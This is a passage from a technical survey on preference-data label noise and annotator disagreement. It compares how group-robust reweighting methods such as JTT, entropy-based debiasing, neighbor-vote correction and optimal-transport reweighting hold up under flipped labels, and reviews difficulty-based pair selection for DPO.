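| 40% always choose long, 60% have no preference and guess | 42% | 30% | 12 points | 60% |

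In the last population nobody prefers the short response, yet it gets 30% of the labels. The developer should correct for noise in the first population, consider separate models in the second, and write a clearer prompt or record a tie in the last. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test that uses only anonymous choices to distinguish two such populations must be wrong at least half the time for one of them. Collecting more labels of the same kind or spreading them over more pairs doesn't help.

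People without a preference may not choose at random. If they tend to pick the longer response, anonymous choices don't determine even the average preference. A 70/30 split in favor of the longer response could then occur without a majority preferring it, if 30% prefer the longer response, 30% prefer the shorter one, and 40% have no preference and default to the longer one.

### Asking the same person twice

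Two changes to the interface recover the missing quantities. Letting annotators abstain shows α directly. Asking the same person to judge the same pair again identifies τ, because disagreement between annotators exceeds an annotator's disagreement with their own earlier labels by exactly half the persistent variance.

To see why, suppose each person has their own probability x of choosing the long response, and x averages P across the population. Two different people disagree with probability 2P(1 − P), which is 42% when P is 0.7. One person asked twice disagrees with themselves with probability 2x(1 − x). Averaged over everybody, this is lower than 2P(1 − P) by twice the variance of x. Because the answers run from −1 to +1 instead of from 0 to 1, τ is four times that variance, so the gap between the two rates is τ/2.

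The table follows this pattern. When people never disagree with themselves, all 42 points of disagreement are persistent. When everyone has the same preference and the same flip rate, a person's second opinion agrees with their first no more often than a stranger's opinion does, so the gap is zero.

Having annotators label the same pair more than once can't distinguish slips from guesses, since both make a person's labels inconsistent. An abstain option identifies guesses but can't separate firm dissent from slips. Determining how common all three are takes both methods, and even then the abstentions don't show whether someone saw a tie or couldn't compare the responses.

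The difficulty is the number of repeats needed to decide, with 95% confidence, whether a developer should correct for noise, personalize or ask for more information. Saravanan and colleagues calculate that, with the thresholds and populations from their own simulations, one pair needs about 9,000 repeats, each from a different person, plus about 36,000 single labels and 570 labels with an abstain option. Sorting 1,000 pairs correctly at once takes about 22,000 repeats per pair.

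These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, since they come from a deliberately cautious inequality. An ordinary margin-of-error calculation for the 70/30 pair suggests that about 220 repeats would be enough to estimate τ to within 0.13 if the average preference were already known. That is still far more than the handful of labels per pair in the most heavily annotated preference datasets.

Developers can instead pool repeat labels across many pairs. The average gap across a set of pairs equals half their average persistent variance, even if some pairs are more lopsided than others. If 1,000 randomly chosen pairs each had two labels from one person and a third from someone else, the average gap would have a margin of error of roughly three to four percentage points.

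The two disagreement rates have to come from the same pairs. Pooling the labels first and calculating one variance for the whole set can make agreement look like disagreement. If everyone chooses the first response on one pair and the second response on another, the pooled labels are evenly split and each person repeats their choices perfectly. That would suggest maximum persistent disagreement, even though everyone agrees on both pairs.

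Pooling also loses the information about individual pairs that reweighting requires. A developer might learn that half of the disagreement in a dataset is persistent without learning which dissenting labels belong to that half. The developer could use this average to judge whether a large λ is dangerous, but not to select pairs for the error set.

The formula also assumes that, given a person's stable preference, their second judgment is independent of their first. People who remember their earlier answer may repeat it. If half of the second labels were copied from memory, intra-annotator disagreement in the all-noise population would fall from 42% to 21%, and the estimate of τ would rise from 0 to 0.42. Waiting between the two judgments reduces this problem, but preferences may change in the meantime. The section on tracking annotators covers results from real repeated judgments.

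### Why comparisons of two responses hide opposing groups

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that a developer cannot, in general, find groups of people who dissent together from single choices, even with a vast number of people and pairs.

Their proof represents each response as a list of features, such as length and level of detail, and each person's reward as a weighted sum of those features. Suppose half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the same weights with the signs reversed. If one half chooses response A with probability P, the other half chooses it with probability 1 − P, so the overall share choosing A is 50% on every pair. The share would also be 50% if nobody cared about any of the features.

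The same argument applies to label noise. Let P be the probability that someone with the majority's weights chooses A. If 30% of people have exactly opposite weights, the share of labels for A is 0.7P + 0.3(1 − P). The share is the same if everyone has the majority's weights and noise flips 30% of labels. Because this holds for every pair, no pattern in anonymous choices could distinguish the opposed minority from the errors.

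Offering a third response distinguishes a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose three answers about eggs are short, medium and long, with lengths coded as −1, 0 and +1. Half the population has a weight of 2 on length and the other half has a weight of −2. Every comparison of two answers splits 50/50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. When people pick the best of all three, 44% choose the short answer, 12% the medium one and 44% the long one. The medium answer's low share reveals the two groups, because indifferent people would choose each answer a third of the time.

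Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier result in econometrics to show that, with unlimited people, the whole distribution of preferences can be recovered even if each person chooses only once, from three responses. The result requires that rewards are weighted sums of features, that the responses vary enough in those features, and that the responses each person sees are unrelated to that person's preferences.

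The benefit of a third option is smaller with limited data. The researchers simulated users, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites, and let each user make one choice. They then trained a language model for each type of user, alternating between estimating which type each user belonged to and training the models. Accuracy for the two opposed personalities was 51.5% and 55.0% when users chose between two phrases, and 58.4% for both when they chose among three. Training on users whose personality was known reached 76.0% and 77.3%, so adding a third option closed only a modest part of the gap.

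Another solution is to collect many varied comparisons from each person and record who made them. This also identifies each person's preferences, but the number of comparisons must grow with the number of features in the reward model, which is very large for a neural network. Economists have found similar benefits from linking a person's answers. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) rarely found contradictions of stable preferences in the choice shares of whole groups, but often found them when they linked each person's answers, under stronger assumptions.

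### Patterns across pairs

Real minorities rarely disagree with the majority about everything. People who prefer brief answers still want a recipe to give the right cooking time. Their disagreement should therefore be concentrated on pairs that differ in length, and a developer can look for that pattern even with one anonymous label per pair.

Suppose 30% of people prefer brevity, everyone else prefers detail, and label noise flips 5% of labels. On pairs of equally sound responses that differ in length, about 32% of labels go against the majority. On pairs of similar length where one response is plainly wrong, only 5% do. If noise were equally likely to flip the label on every pair, it could account for at most 5% of labels in either set, and the remaining disagreement with the majority in the first set would need another explanation connected to length.

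Differences in how carefully annotators read could also explain the split. Suppose every annotator would prefer the short response after reading both to the end, but 68% of labels come from people who skim and choose whichever response looks more thorough. The labels would show the same 68/32 split, connected to the same visible feature, and the dissenters would be the careful readers. Or everyone might prefer the long response, while annotators paid by the task choose the short one to save time. The pattern rules out evenly spread mistakes, but it fits systematic annotator error as well as it fits a minority with different preferences.

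Asking the same annotator again doesn't fully solve this problem either, because someone who skims today will probably skim next month and give the same label. Saravanan and colleagues warn that τ includes any stable difference between annotators, such as differences in evaluation standards or in how they read the task. An annotator who always misreads an instruction therefore adds to persistent variance just as one with an unusual preference does. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to point out the overlooked sentence or clarify the instruction, then see whether the annotator changes their answer.

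## Experiments that add known label errors to benchmarks

The calculations in the last section used a hypothetical first model that always follows a shortcut. Several research teams have tested real networks by adding label errors to benchmarks whose groups they already know. They flip a fixed share of the training labels at random, train a model, and measure its worst-group accuracy on unaltered test examples. They know how much noise they added, but no developer knows how much a preference dataset contains.

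Most of these tests use flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. If all annotators shared the same preferences, published agreement figures would correspond to similar flip rates, from 11% to 28%.

Three benchmarks appear in most of this work. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which 240 (5%) show a waterbird on a land background or a landbird on a water background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to predict whether a person has blond hair. Models rely on gender to do this because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In CivilComments, the task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and the groups depend on whether the comment mentions an identity such as a religion or a gender. Researchers define these groups differently, so CivilComments figures are not comparable between studies.

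### Just Train Twice under added noise

In *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, Oh et al. (2022) trained JTT, Learning from Failure and their own entropy-based method on both image benchmarks. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Benchmark | Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
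| Waterbirds | Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Waterbirds | Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| Waterbirds | Entropy-based debiasing | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA | Ordinary training | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA | Just Train Twice | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| CelebA | Learning from Failure | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| CelebA | Entropy-based debiasing | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

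Ordinary training lost at most six points, so the networks themselves were robust to the noise, but JTT was not. On Waterbirds, flipping a tenth of the labels took JTT from 16 points ahead of ordinary training to 8 points behind.

At higher flip rates, the model learned the task backward. JTT's average accuracy on Waterbirds at 30% noise was 10.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Reversing every prediction would have given 89.3%, the same average accuracy that ordinary training reached on equally noisy labels.

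The earlier formula for extra weight on dissenting labels predicts this reversal. Oh and colleagues added 50 extra copies of each Waterbirds error, and at that weight the wrong label outweighs the right one whenever fewer than about 98% of the labels on similar images are right. The formula also predicts a reversal at 10% noise, but JTT's average accuracy there was still 67.0%. The first model may have memorized some flipped labels during its 50 epochs (passes through the data), which would have kept them out of the error set and could explain the milder result.

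On CelebA with 20% label noise, JTT's worst-group accuracy averaged 24.5% with a standard deviation of 36 points, which suggests that some runs still worked while others failed.

Learning from Failure held up on Waterbirds but collapsed on CelebA at the lowest noise level. Incorrect weights may have done little harm on Waterbirds because the method had little effect there to begin with. Without flipped labels, it beat ordinary training by only 2 points on Waterbirds, compared with 30 points on CelebA. But this doesn't explain JTT, which gained more on CelebA than on Waterbirds and also held up better on CelebA at 10% noise.

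The failure is easier to see in a small artificial dataset with 1,000 majority points, which a shortcut classified correctly, and 5 minority points, which it misclassified. The researchers gave each point a random label with probability 20%. Half of those labels would be right by chance, so about 100 points had wrong labels, twenty times the number of minority points. JTT learned a boundary that suited the minority and ignored the majority entirely. This resembles the "shorter is better" model from the last section.

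The researchers also tested a dataset with natural noise, where the task was to predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein. The laboratory measurements varied with experimental conditions. Adding extra copies of the 500 examples with the highest loss raised the worst group's mean squared error from 0.86 to 1.20, while the entropy-based method lowered it to 0.79. The results varied a good deal between runs, but their direction matches that of the results with artificially flipped labels.

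### Why uncertainty selects different examples

Entropy-based debiasing (END) keeps JTT's two rounds of training, but its second round copies the examples about which the first model is most uncertain. If the model gives one of two classes probability p, the entropy of its prediction is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when p is one half, and it falls toward zero as the model becomes certain. The formula doesn't include the label, so once the model has finished training, a wrong label can make an example's loss very high but cannot affect its entropy.

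Suppose a model gives "waterbird" a probability of 98% for a picture of a duck on a pond. It gives only 55% for a duck in a forest, because the evidence in that picture conflicts.

| Image | Label | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on a pond | Waterbird | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Duck on a pond | Landbird (flipped) | 3.91 | 0.10 |
| Duck in a forest | Waterbird | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Duck in a forest | Landbird (flipped) | 0.80 | 0.69 |

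Selecting examples by high loss picks the mislabeled duck on the pond first, while selecting by high entropy picks the duck in the forest, regardless of its label.

Oh and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified case, a linear model with many features that are independent within each class. In this case, the most uncertain examples are nearly always ones on which the usual cues are weak, and they are no more likely than average to be mislabeled. Wrong labels are instead concentrated among the examples with the highest loss. If a share η of all labels is wrong and a method selects the share θ of examples with the highest loss, at least η/θ of the selected examples are mislabeled, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of features grows. For example, if 10% of labels are wrong, at least half of the top fifth by loss is mislabeled, as is almost all of the top twentieth.

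At a 30% flip rate, about 70% of the labels that END copies should be right, so on balance the extra copies train the model toward the right answer. By contrast, most of the labels in a noisy error set are wrong and train it toward the wrong answer.

The method depends on the first model making uncertain predictions on cue-conflicting examples. A network that relied only on the background would assign a 98% probability to "landbird" for the duck in the forest, and its entropy would be as low as for the duck on the pond. To prevent this, the researchers penalized confident predictions and averaged several snapshots of the network. They also used a training loss that cannot exceed 2 on any example, to make the network less likely to memorize flipped labels. On Waterbirds with 30% noise, up to 30% of the selected images came from the minority groups, compared with 5% of the training data.

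With neither the confidence penalty nor the capped loss, END reached 71.6% on Waterbirds at 30% label noise, compared with 2.7% for JTT. Most of the improvement therefore came from selecting examples by entropy instead of error. On Waterbirds, the two additions helped only when used together, and using just one gave a worse result than using neither.

Protection against noise is not enough on its own either. Ordinary training with a loss designed for noisy labels reached a worst-group accuracy of only 65% to 67% on Waterbirds at every noise level. The flipped labels had little effect, but the model still relied on the background.

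### Selecting by error compared with knowing the groups

A method that is given each example's group can add weight to a minority without using errors. Comparing it with an error-based method shows how much of the damage comes from the label noise itself and how much comes from using errors to identify the minority.

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, made this comparison with methods that retrain only a network's last layer. The earlier layers turn each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the last layer is a simple linear classifier that reads it. Two of their methods select by error:

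- SELF collects the examples that the existing network misclassifies, keeps those with the highest loss, balances the classes, and trains the last layer on these examples alone.
- RAD first trains a deliberately simple classifier on the embeddings. It then trains a new last layer on all the data with extra weight on the simple classifier's errors, as JTT does.

Group upweighting, the comparison method, gives every group the same total weight. It uses the same noisy class labels but is given each image's correct background.

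| Method, on Waterbirds | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group upweighting | 91.6% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 84.8% |
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

The very large difference between SELF and group upweighting overstates the effect of selecting by error, because SELF trains only on the examples with the highest losses, which are the most likely to be mislabeled. RAD is a closer comparison because it also trains on all the data and differs from group upweighting mainly in which examples get extra weight. Adding label errors widened the gap between these two methods from at most half a point to 65 points. The errors lowered group upweighting's score by about 7 points, so most of RAD's loss came from how it chose its examples.

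RAD failed even though its retraining images contained no background shortcut to correct. These were the Waterbirds validation images, which include 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and the waterbirds are split evenly too. The network had also been trained on clean labels before the retraining. An accurate network misclassifies few correctly labeled images, so most of the images it appears to get wrong are mislabeled.

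A more robust first model doesn't solve this problem. When Stromberg and colleagues trained RAD's first classifier with a loss that resists label noise, its errors still included the minority examples at every noise level, but they also included more mislabeled majority examples as noise increased. The classifier had correctly rejected the flipped labels on these majority examples, but RAD treated them as errors and gave them extra weight. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 79.3% without flips to 46.5% at 20% noise.

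The damage varied by benchmark. On CelebA, RAD fell from 81.8% at 10% noise to zero at 20%. On CivilComments, it scored 77.5% at 20% noise and 54.4% at 30%. On a set of colored handwritten digits, it lost less than five points even at 30% noise. The settings may explain part of this variation. The researchers allowed RAD a weight as low as 1, which is no extra weight, on the digits and CivilComments, but required a weight of at least 5 on the other two benchmarks.

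Knowing the groups does not make a method robust to label errors if the loss still determines the weights. Group DRO receives a group label for every training example and continually moves weight toward the group with the highest loss. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% with no flipped labels to 72.9% at 10% noise and 52.2% at 30%. They trained the whole network on noisy labels, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for group upweighting.

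### Correcting labels by a vote of neighbors

Stromberg and colleagues proposed cleaning the labels before looking for errors. Their method replaces each training example's label with the majority label among the examples whose embeddings are closest to it. RAD or SELF then runs on the new labels.

The vote works because a well-trained network places images of the same class close together. If all the neighbors truly belong to the same class and 20% of labels are flipped, a vote of 5 neighbors is wrong about 6% of the time, and a vote of 21 about 0.1%. At 30% noise, a vote of 21 is wrong about 2.6% of the time. The researchers likewise found that noisier labels required more neighbors.

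With this correction, RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at 30% noise rose from 19.5% to 86.9%. On CelebA it rose from zero to 79.5%. The corrected version of SELF reached 82.4% on Waterbirds, but its results varied widely between runs.

These results came from embeddings that a network had learned from clean labels. When Jo and colleagues applied the noise to the whole training process, the corrected version of RAD fell from 91.0% without flips to 68.9% at 30% noise. This was still far better than JTT's result, but 18 points below the figure with clean embeddings.

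The vote also depends on errors being spread evenly, so that most of an example's neighbors have the right label. Jo and colleagues tested what happens when errors are uneven by flipping labels only in the minority groups.

| Share of minority labels flipped, on Waterbirds | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD with neighbor correction | 88.1% | 77.5% | 72.6% | 52.9% | 17.9% | 7.5% |
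| Optimal-transport reweighting | 90.0% | 89.0% | 86.4% | 84.8% | 82.4% | 78.3% |

The minority groups contain 240 images, so flipping 60% of their labels changes about 144 labels, or 3% of the training set. A developer who checked a random sample would find about 97% of the labels correct. Yet these errors reduced the corrected method's worst-group accuracy to 7.5%.

The vote fails here because an image's neighbors tend to come from its own group, so their labels are often wrong too. If 60% of the labels around a waterbird in a forest are wrong, a vote of 21 neighbors will be right only about 17% of the time. It will leave most of the wrong labels unchanged and overwrite most of the right ones. Some neighbors may be landbirds in similar forests, whose correct labels push the vote further in the wrong direction. The effect on CelebA was smaller, a fall from 79.4% to 63.7% over the same range.

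### Trimming the highest losses

Another approach is to discard the examples with the very highest losses, on the assumption that they are errors. DORO, a form of DRO that Runtian Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes a set share of the examples at each training step, starting with those with the highest loss. It then applies DRO to the rest, so the extra weight goes to examples with high but not extreme losses. Computing these weights requires no group labels, but the developer has to choose how much to trim.

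Trimming the highest-loss examples works only if mislabeled examples have higher losses than minority examples. Suppose 10% of Waterbirds labels are flipped and a model follows the background with equal confidence on every image. About 456 flipped majority images and 216 correctly labeled minority images would then have the same high loss. Trimming a tenth of the dataset would remove about 480 of these images at random, leaving roughly 130 flipped majority images and 62 correctly labeled minority images. Most of the correctly labeled minority images would be gone, and their share of the high-loss images would still be 32%.

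The simplified case that Oh and colleagues analyzed is much more favorable to DORO. In that case the model almost never misclassifies a correctly labeled example, so the 10% of examples with the highest losses would be almost entirely the 10% that are mislabeled. Trimming them would remove the noise, and the uncertain examples would then have the highest losses. Whether DORO helps therefore depends on how confidently the model gets the minority wrong. A later section covers claims that the losses of mislabeled and minority examples also change differently during training.

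Even in the favorable case, the developer needs to know the flip rate, which they cannot determine from one label per pair alone. Trimming too little leaves errors at the top of the ranking, where DRO gives them the most weight, and trimming too much removes the minority's examples.

### Using a clean reference set

The remaining methods test whether each training example improves performance on a separate set of examples with trustworthy class and group labels. A mislabeled example therefore does not gain weight just because its loss is high.

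Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, set aside a tenth of the training data and trained a network on the rest. They then adjusted the weight of each example they had set aside and retrained the last layer after every adjustment. An influence function supplies the direction of the adjustment by estimating how a slightly larger weight on one training example would change the loss on the clean target set:

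influence = −(target gradient) · H⁻¹ · (example gradient)

A gradient describes how a loss changes as the model's parameters change, and H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the training loss. If an example's influence is negative, increasing its weight would lower the target loss, so the method does so. The calculation prioritizes the groups with the highest loss in the target set. Retraining only the last layer makes H small enough to compute exactly.

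On Waterbirds without added noise, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9%. Flipping up to 40% of the labels in the held-out data lowered accuracy only slightly. Nearly all the mislabeled minority images received weights close to zero.

This was an easier test than the ones JTT failed. The researchers had set aside only 479 of the 4,795 training images, so they flipped at most about 192 labels, and the network had learned its embeddings from clean labels. The method also used 600 clean images with group labels as its target and a similar number to choose its settings, so it had more clean images than images to clean. On the unaltered benchmark, an older method that retrained the last layer on group-balanced validation images also reached 92.9%. A developer with that much clean data on a small problem may not need the noisy labels. The influence method had a clearer advantage on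 a larger dataset of sentence pairs, at 78.5% compared with 74.7%.

Jo and colleagues use optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another. One distribution consists of the training examples and the other of a reference set with the desired mix of groups. Moving weight between two examples costs the squared distance between their embeddings, and the method only matches examples that have the same class label. The solution assigns every training example a value f, which measures how much harder the rearrangement would become if that example had more weight. Training then uses weights proportional to

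exp(−f/τ)

where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. For example, suppose a landbird in a forest has the wrong label "waterbird". The method compares it with reference images of waterbirds in forests, finds that it looks different from them, and gives it a low weight. An ordinary duck on a pond also gets a low weight because the training data already contains so many of them.

At 30% noise, this method's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 85.3% on Waterbirds and from 90.4% to 78.2% on CelebA. The CelebA result was almost the same as END's 77.8%. The method also performed much better than neighbor correction when the flips were confined to minority groups, because its reference labels stayed clean.

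The reference set came from the 1,199 Waterbirds validation images, which have both class and group labels. About 60 reference images were enough to reach 89.8% accuracy on the unaltered training data, although the researchers still used the validation set to choose their settings. Errors in the reference set did more harm. Flipping 30% of its class labels lowered accuracy to 82.5%, even with clean training labels.

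| Method | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Trusted data it used |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based debiasing | 82.8% without flips, 81.8% at 30% | Validation images with group labels, to choose settings |
| RAD with neighbor correction, noise throughout | 91.0% without flips, 68.9% at 30% | Validation images with group labels, to choose settings |
| Influence-based reweighting | 92.9% without flips, slightly lower with 40% flipped in a tenth of the data | 600 target images with group labels, and about as many to choose settings |
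| Optimal-transport reweighting | 90.9% without flips, 85.3% at 30% | Reference images from a group-labeled set of 1,199, also used to choose settings |

Trusted validation data can also show when reweighting has stopped helping. Jo and colleagues tested AFR, a method that gives high-loss examples more weight when retraining the last layer, on CivilComments. At 30% label noise, its worst-group accuracy fell only from 66.2% to 63.3%. They attribute the small drop partly to the settings search, which chose nearly equal weights because strongly unequal ones did badly on the validation set. A developer without trusted validation data would not have had this warning.

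### Applying the results to preference pairs

These experiments most closely match a preference dataset that contains both cue-conflicting pairs with a right answer and accidental label errors. JTT's failure did not depend on the inputs being images. However, the size of the damage would differ, since it depends on the weight given to misranked pairs, the rarity of the useful pairs and how much noise the first model memorizes. For example, doubling the weight of misranked pairs would not have the same effect as copying them 50 times.

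Accidental errors in preference data are also unlikely to be evenly spread. Annotators probably make more mistakes on long or technical responses, and a confusing instruction could affect one topic more than others. The experiment with flips confined to minority groups is therefore the more worrying comparison. Even when the overall flip rate is low, a small group of pairs can have a high error rate if most of the errors fall within it.

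We can learn less from these experiments about contested pairs, because those pairs may have no true label and the disagreement over them may not be random. Waterbirds has no equivalent of an annotator who prefers short answers. Worst-group accuracy is also hard to define for contested pairs, since the researcher must first decide whose label counts as correct.

A neighbor vote could overrule a real minority preference here. Suppose 30% of annotators firmly prefer brief answers, everyone else prefers detail, and each pair has one label. A pair's embedding describes the prompt and the responses but not the annotator, so when someone who prefers brevity labels a pair, its neighbors mostly carry labels from people who prefer detail. By the earlier arithmetic for 30% noise, a vote of 21 neighbors would side with the minority only about 2.6% of the time. The cleaned dataset would look almost unanimous,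 and the developer would see this as a successful correction.

The vote also depends on embeddings that separate right answers from wrong ones. The Waterbirds networks had such embeddings, but one of the reward models in the study of cultural preferences reached only 62.1% accuracy on held-out pairs after ordinary fine-tuning. If a reward model's embeddings group pairs mainly by length, the neighbors of a cue-conflicting pair could outvote its correct label too.

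Selecting by entropy avoids overwriting anyone's label, but it would probably not find the pairs that annotators disagree on. A reward model is uncertain when it gives two responses nearly equal scores, and in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 experiments described earlier, a small score difference was no better than chance at detecting disagreement. END might still help with cue-conflicting pairs if the first reward model were unsure about them, but it has no mechanism for finding people whose tastes differ from the majority's.

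Jo and colleagues selected their reference groups by hand for each benchmark, choosing non-blond women and blond men for CelebA. This is reasonable when the researcher knows which shortcut to correct and the labels are factual. In preference data, the same choice determines which minority the model will serve. If people who like detail labeled the reference pairs, the influence method would push the weights of a brevity-lover's labels toward zero, much as it did with the mislabeled birds. It would favor those same labels if the reference pairs came from people who like brevity.

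The two groups still conflict when the reference set includes both. Suppose the groups give opposite labels to the same pair, and let q be the probability that the reward model assigns to the long response. The loss is −log q for the group that chose the long response and −log(1 − q) for the group that chose the short one. The larger loss is smallest when q is 0.5, so a method that minimizes the worst group's loss would score the two responses equally, regardless of the groups' sizes.

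## Experiments on language model preference data

In the image experiments, researchers could measure the damage from label noise because they knew every bird's species. Preference data has no known correct labels, so researchers have instead changed how training treats the pairs that are difficult for a model or that it gets wrong, and checked whether the resulting model improved. They have dropped these pairs, trained only on them, flipped their labels and reduced their weight. The results look contradictory, partly because studies define "difficult" differently.

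Most of the experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the language model, called the reference model, and gives each response an implicit reward:

implicit reward = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

Here β is a constant, and the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with these implicit rewards as the scores. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the model ten times as likely as the reference model to write the long answer about boiling an egg, and half as likely to write the short one. The reward gap is 0.1 × log 20, or 0.30, in favor of the long answer. The loss is 0.55 if the annotator chose the long answer and 0.85 if they chose the short one. Before training, every gap is zero and every loss is 0.69, so a loss above 0.69 means that the model gives a higher reward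 to the answer the annotator rejected.

### Three meanings of "difficult"

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the difficulty of a preference pair by its validation loss. Gao, Li and colleagues split a dataset in half, train a DPO model on each half and measure its loss on the pairs in the other half. They do this three times and average the results. Each model is tested only on pairs it did not train on, so memorizing a pair's label cannot lower its measured loss.

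Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, compute implicit rewards with a language model that has already been through preference training elsewhere. They subtract the rejected response's reward from the chosen response's and select the tenth of pairs with the smallest gaps. They rank gaps by signed value, so a gap of −3 comes before a gap of 0. They describe the selected pairs as borderline cases on which the model is uncertain, but if the model misranks more than a tenth of the dataset, the selection contains only misranked pairs and no borderline ones.

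*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the margin as the difference between the ratings that language models gave the two responses when the dataset was built. The higher-rated response is the chosen one, so the margin is never negative. A small margin means that the models rated the two responses as similar in quality.

These definitions treat the same pair differently:

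| Pair | Validation loss | Signed reward gap | Rating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater mistakenly scored the worse response much higher | High, so difficult | Very negative, so selected first | Large, so easy |
| The short response is much better, but models prefer the long one | High, so difficult | Very negative, so selected first | Large, so easy |
| The responses are almost equally good, and models score them equally | Near 0.69, so intermediate | Near zero, so selected later | Small, so difficult |

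The first two measures can't distinguish a label error from a cue-conflicting pair, and the third detects neither. The table also shows that differences in terminology explain only part of the contradiction, since Gao and colleagues drop much the same kind of pair that Qi and colleagues select, and both report better models.

### Dropping difficult pairs, or training only on them

Gao and colleagues trained four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets. All four improved when trained on only the easier half of UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI ratings, and when trained on only the easiest 60% of Argilla, a smaller, more carefully curated dataset. The order of the remaining pairs made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out difficult pairs. The benefit was larger on UltraFeedback, which contains known labeling errors.

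Pang and colleagues later ran the same method as a baseline, with mixed results. Both teams used AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers to 805 prompts against GPT-4-Turbo's. A length-controlled version of the score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The teams used different judges, so the scores below can be compared only within a row.

| Experiment | Win rate, all pairs | Win rate, difficult pairs dropped | Length-controlled, all pairs | Length-controlled, difficult pairs dropped |
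|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao: Mistral 7B | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Gao: Llama 3 8B | 15.5% | 25.3% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Pang: Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 5.5% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Pang: Llama 3 8B | 16.8% | 30.4% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| Pang: Llama 3 8B, Argilla data | 12.2% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Pang: Llama 3 8B Instruct | 20.3% | 1.1% | 19.5% | 3.3% |

The values in the last row are so low that a problem with the training setup may have caused them. In the fourth row, the raw win rate nearly doubled while the length-controlled one fell slightly, which suggests that much of the gain came from longer answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favor longer responses and suspect a bias in the data. Another possible reason is that the method dropped cue-conflicting pairs in which the shorter response was better, which would remove the evidence against "longer is better".

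Some of the dropped pairs probably had correct labels. When Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data, a model with 3 billion parameters did best with the easiest 64% of pairs, and one with 14 billion did best with the easiest 81%. A larger model can pick up a subtle difference in quality that a smaller one misses, but it should not benefit from a wrong label. The result therefore fits the researchers' view that difficult pairs exceed a model's capacity, at least for the pairs between the two cutoffs. It is weak evidence about the hardest 19%, since even the larger model did better without them.

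Qi and colleagues trained on the 10% of each dataset with the smallest reward gaps. They tested reward models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known.

| Training dataset | Lowest-gap tenth | Random tenth | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human choices) | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (human choices) | 70.5% | 68.0% | 71.1% |
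| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

The selected tenth beat a random tenth in all five cases, although the full dataset was still slightly better in four. The largest improvements over random selection came on RewardBench's harder chat questions, where accuracy rose from 52% to 63% with SHP and from 64% to 78% with Skywork.

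This method resembles SELF, which trained only on high-loss errors and collapsed on noisy bird images. If most of the selected labels had been wrong, these reward models would have learned to prefer worse responses and scored below 50%. Most of the labels must therefore have been right by RewardBench's standard, including the labels on any pairs the selecting model misranked.

Results may differ for the pairs with the very lowest gaps. When Qi and colleagues selected only 5% of SHP, accuracy fell to 62.8%. That subset still had about 19,000 pairs, while 7,700 Skywork pairs produced 75.9% accuracy, so its size probably doesn't fully explain the drop. Label errors concentrated among the most negative gaps could explain the result, but so could an unusual mix of topics.

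Training with DPO on the lowest-gap tenth of each dataset gave win rates 0.2 to 2.7 points higher than training on the full dataset. A random tenth also beat the full data on three of the four datasets, so part of this gain came from training on less data. The lowest-gap tenth beat the random tenth by only 0.8 to 2.0 points.

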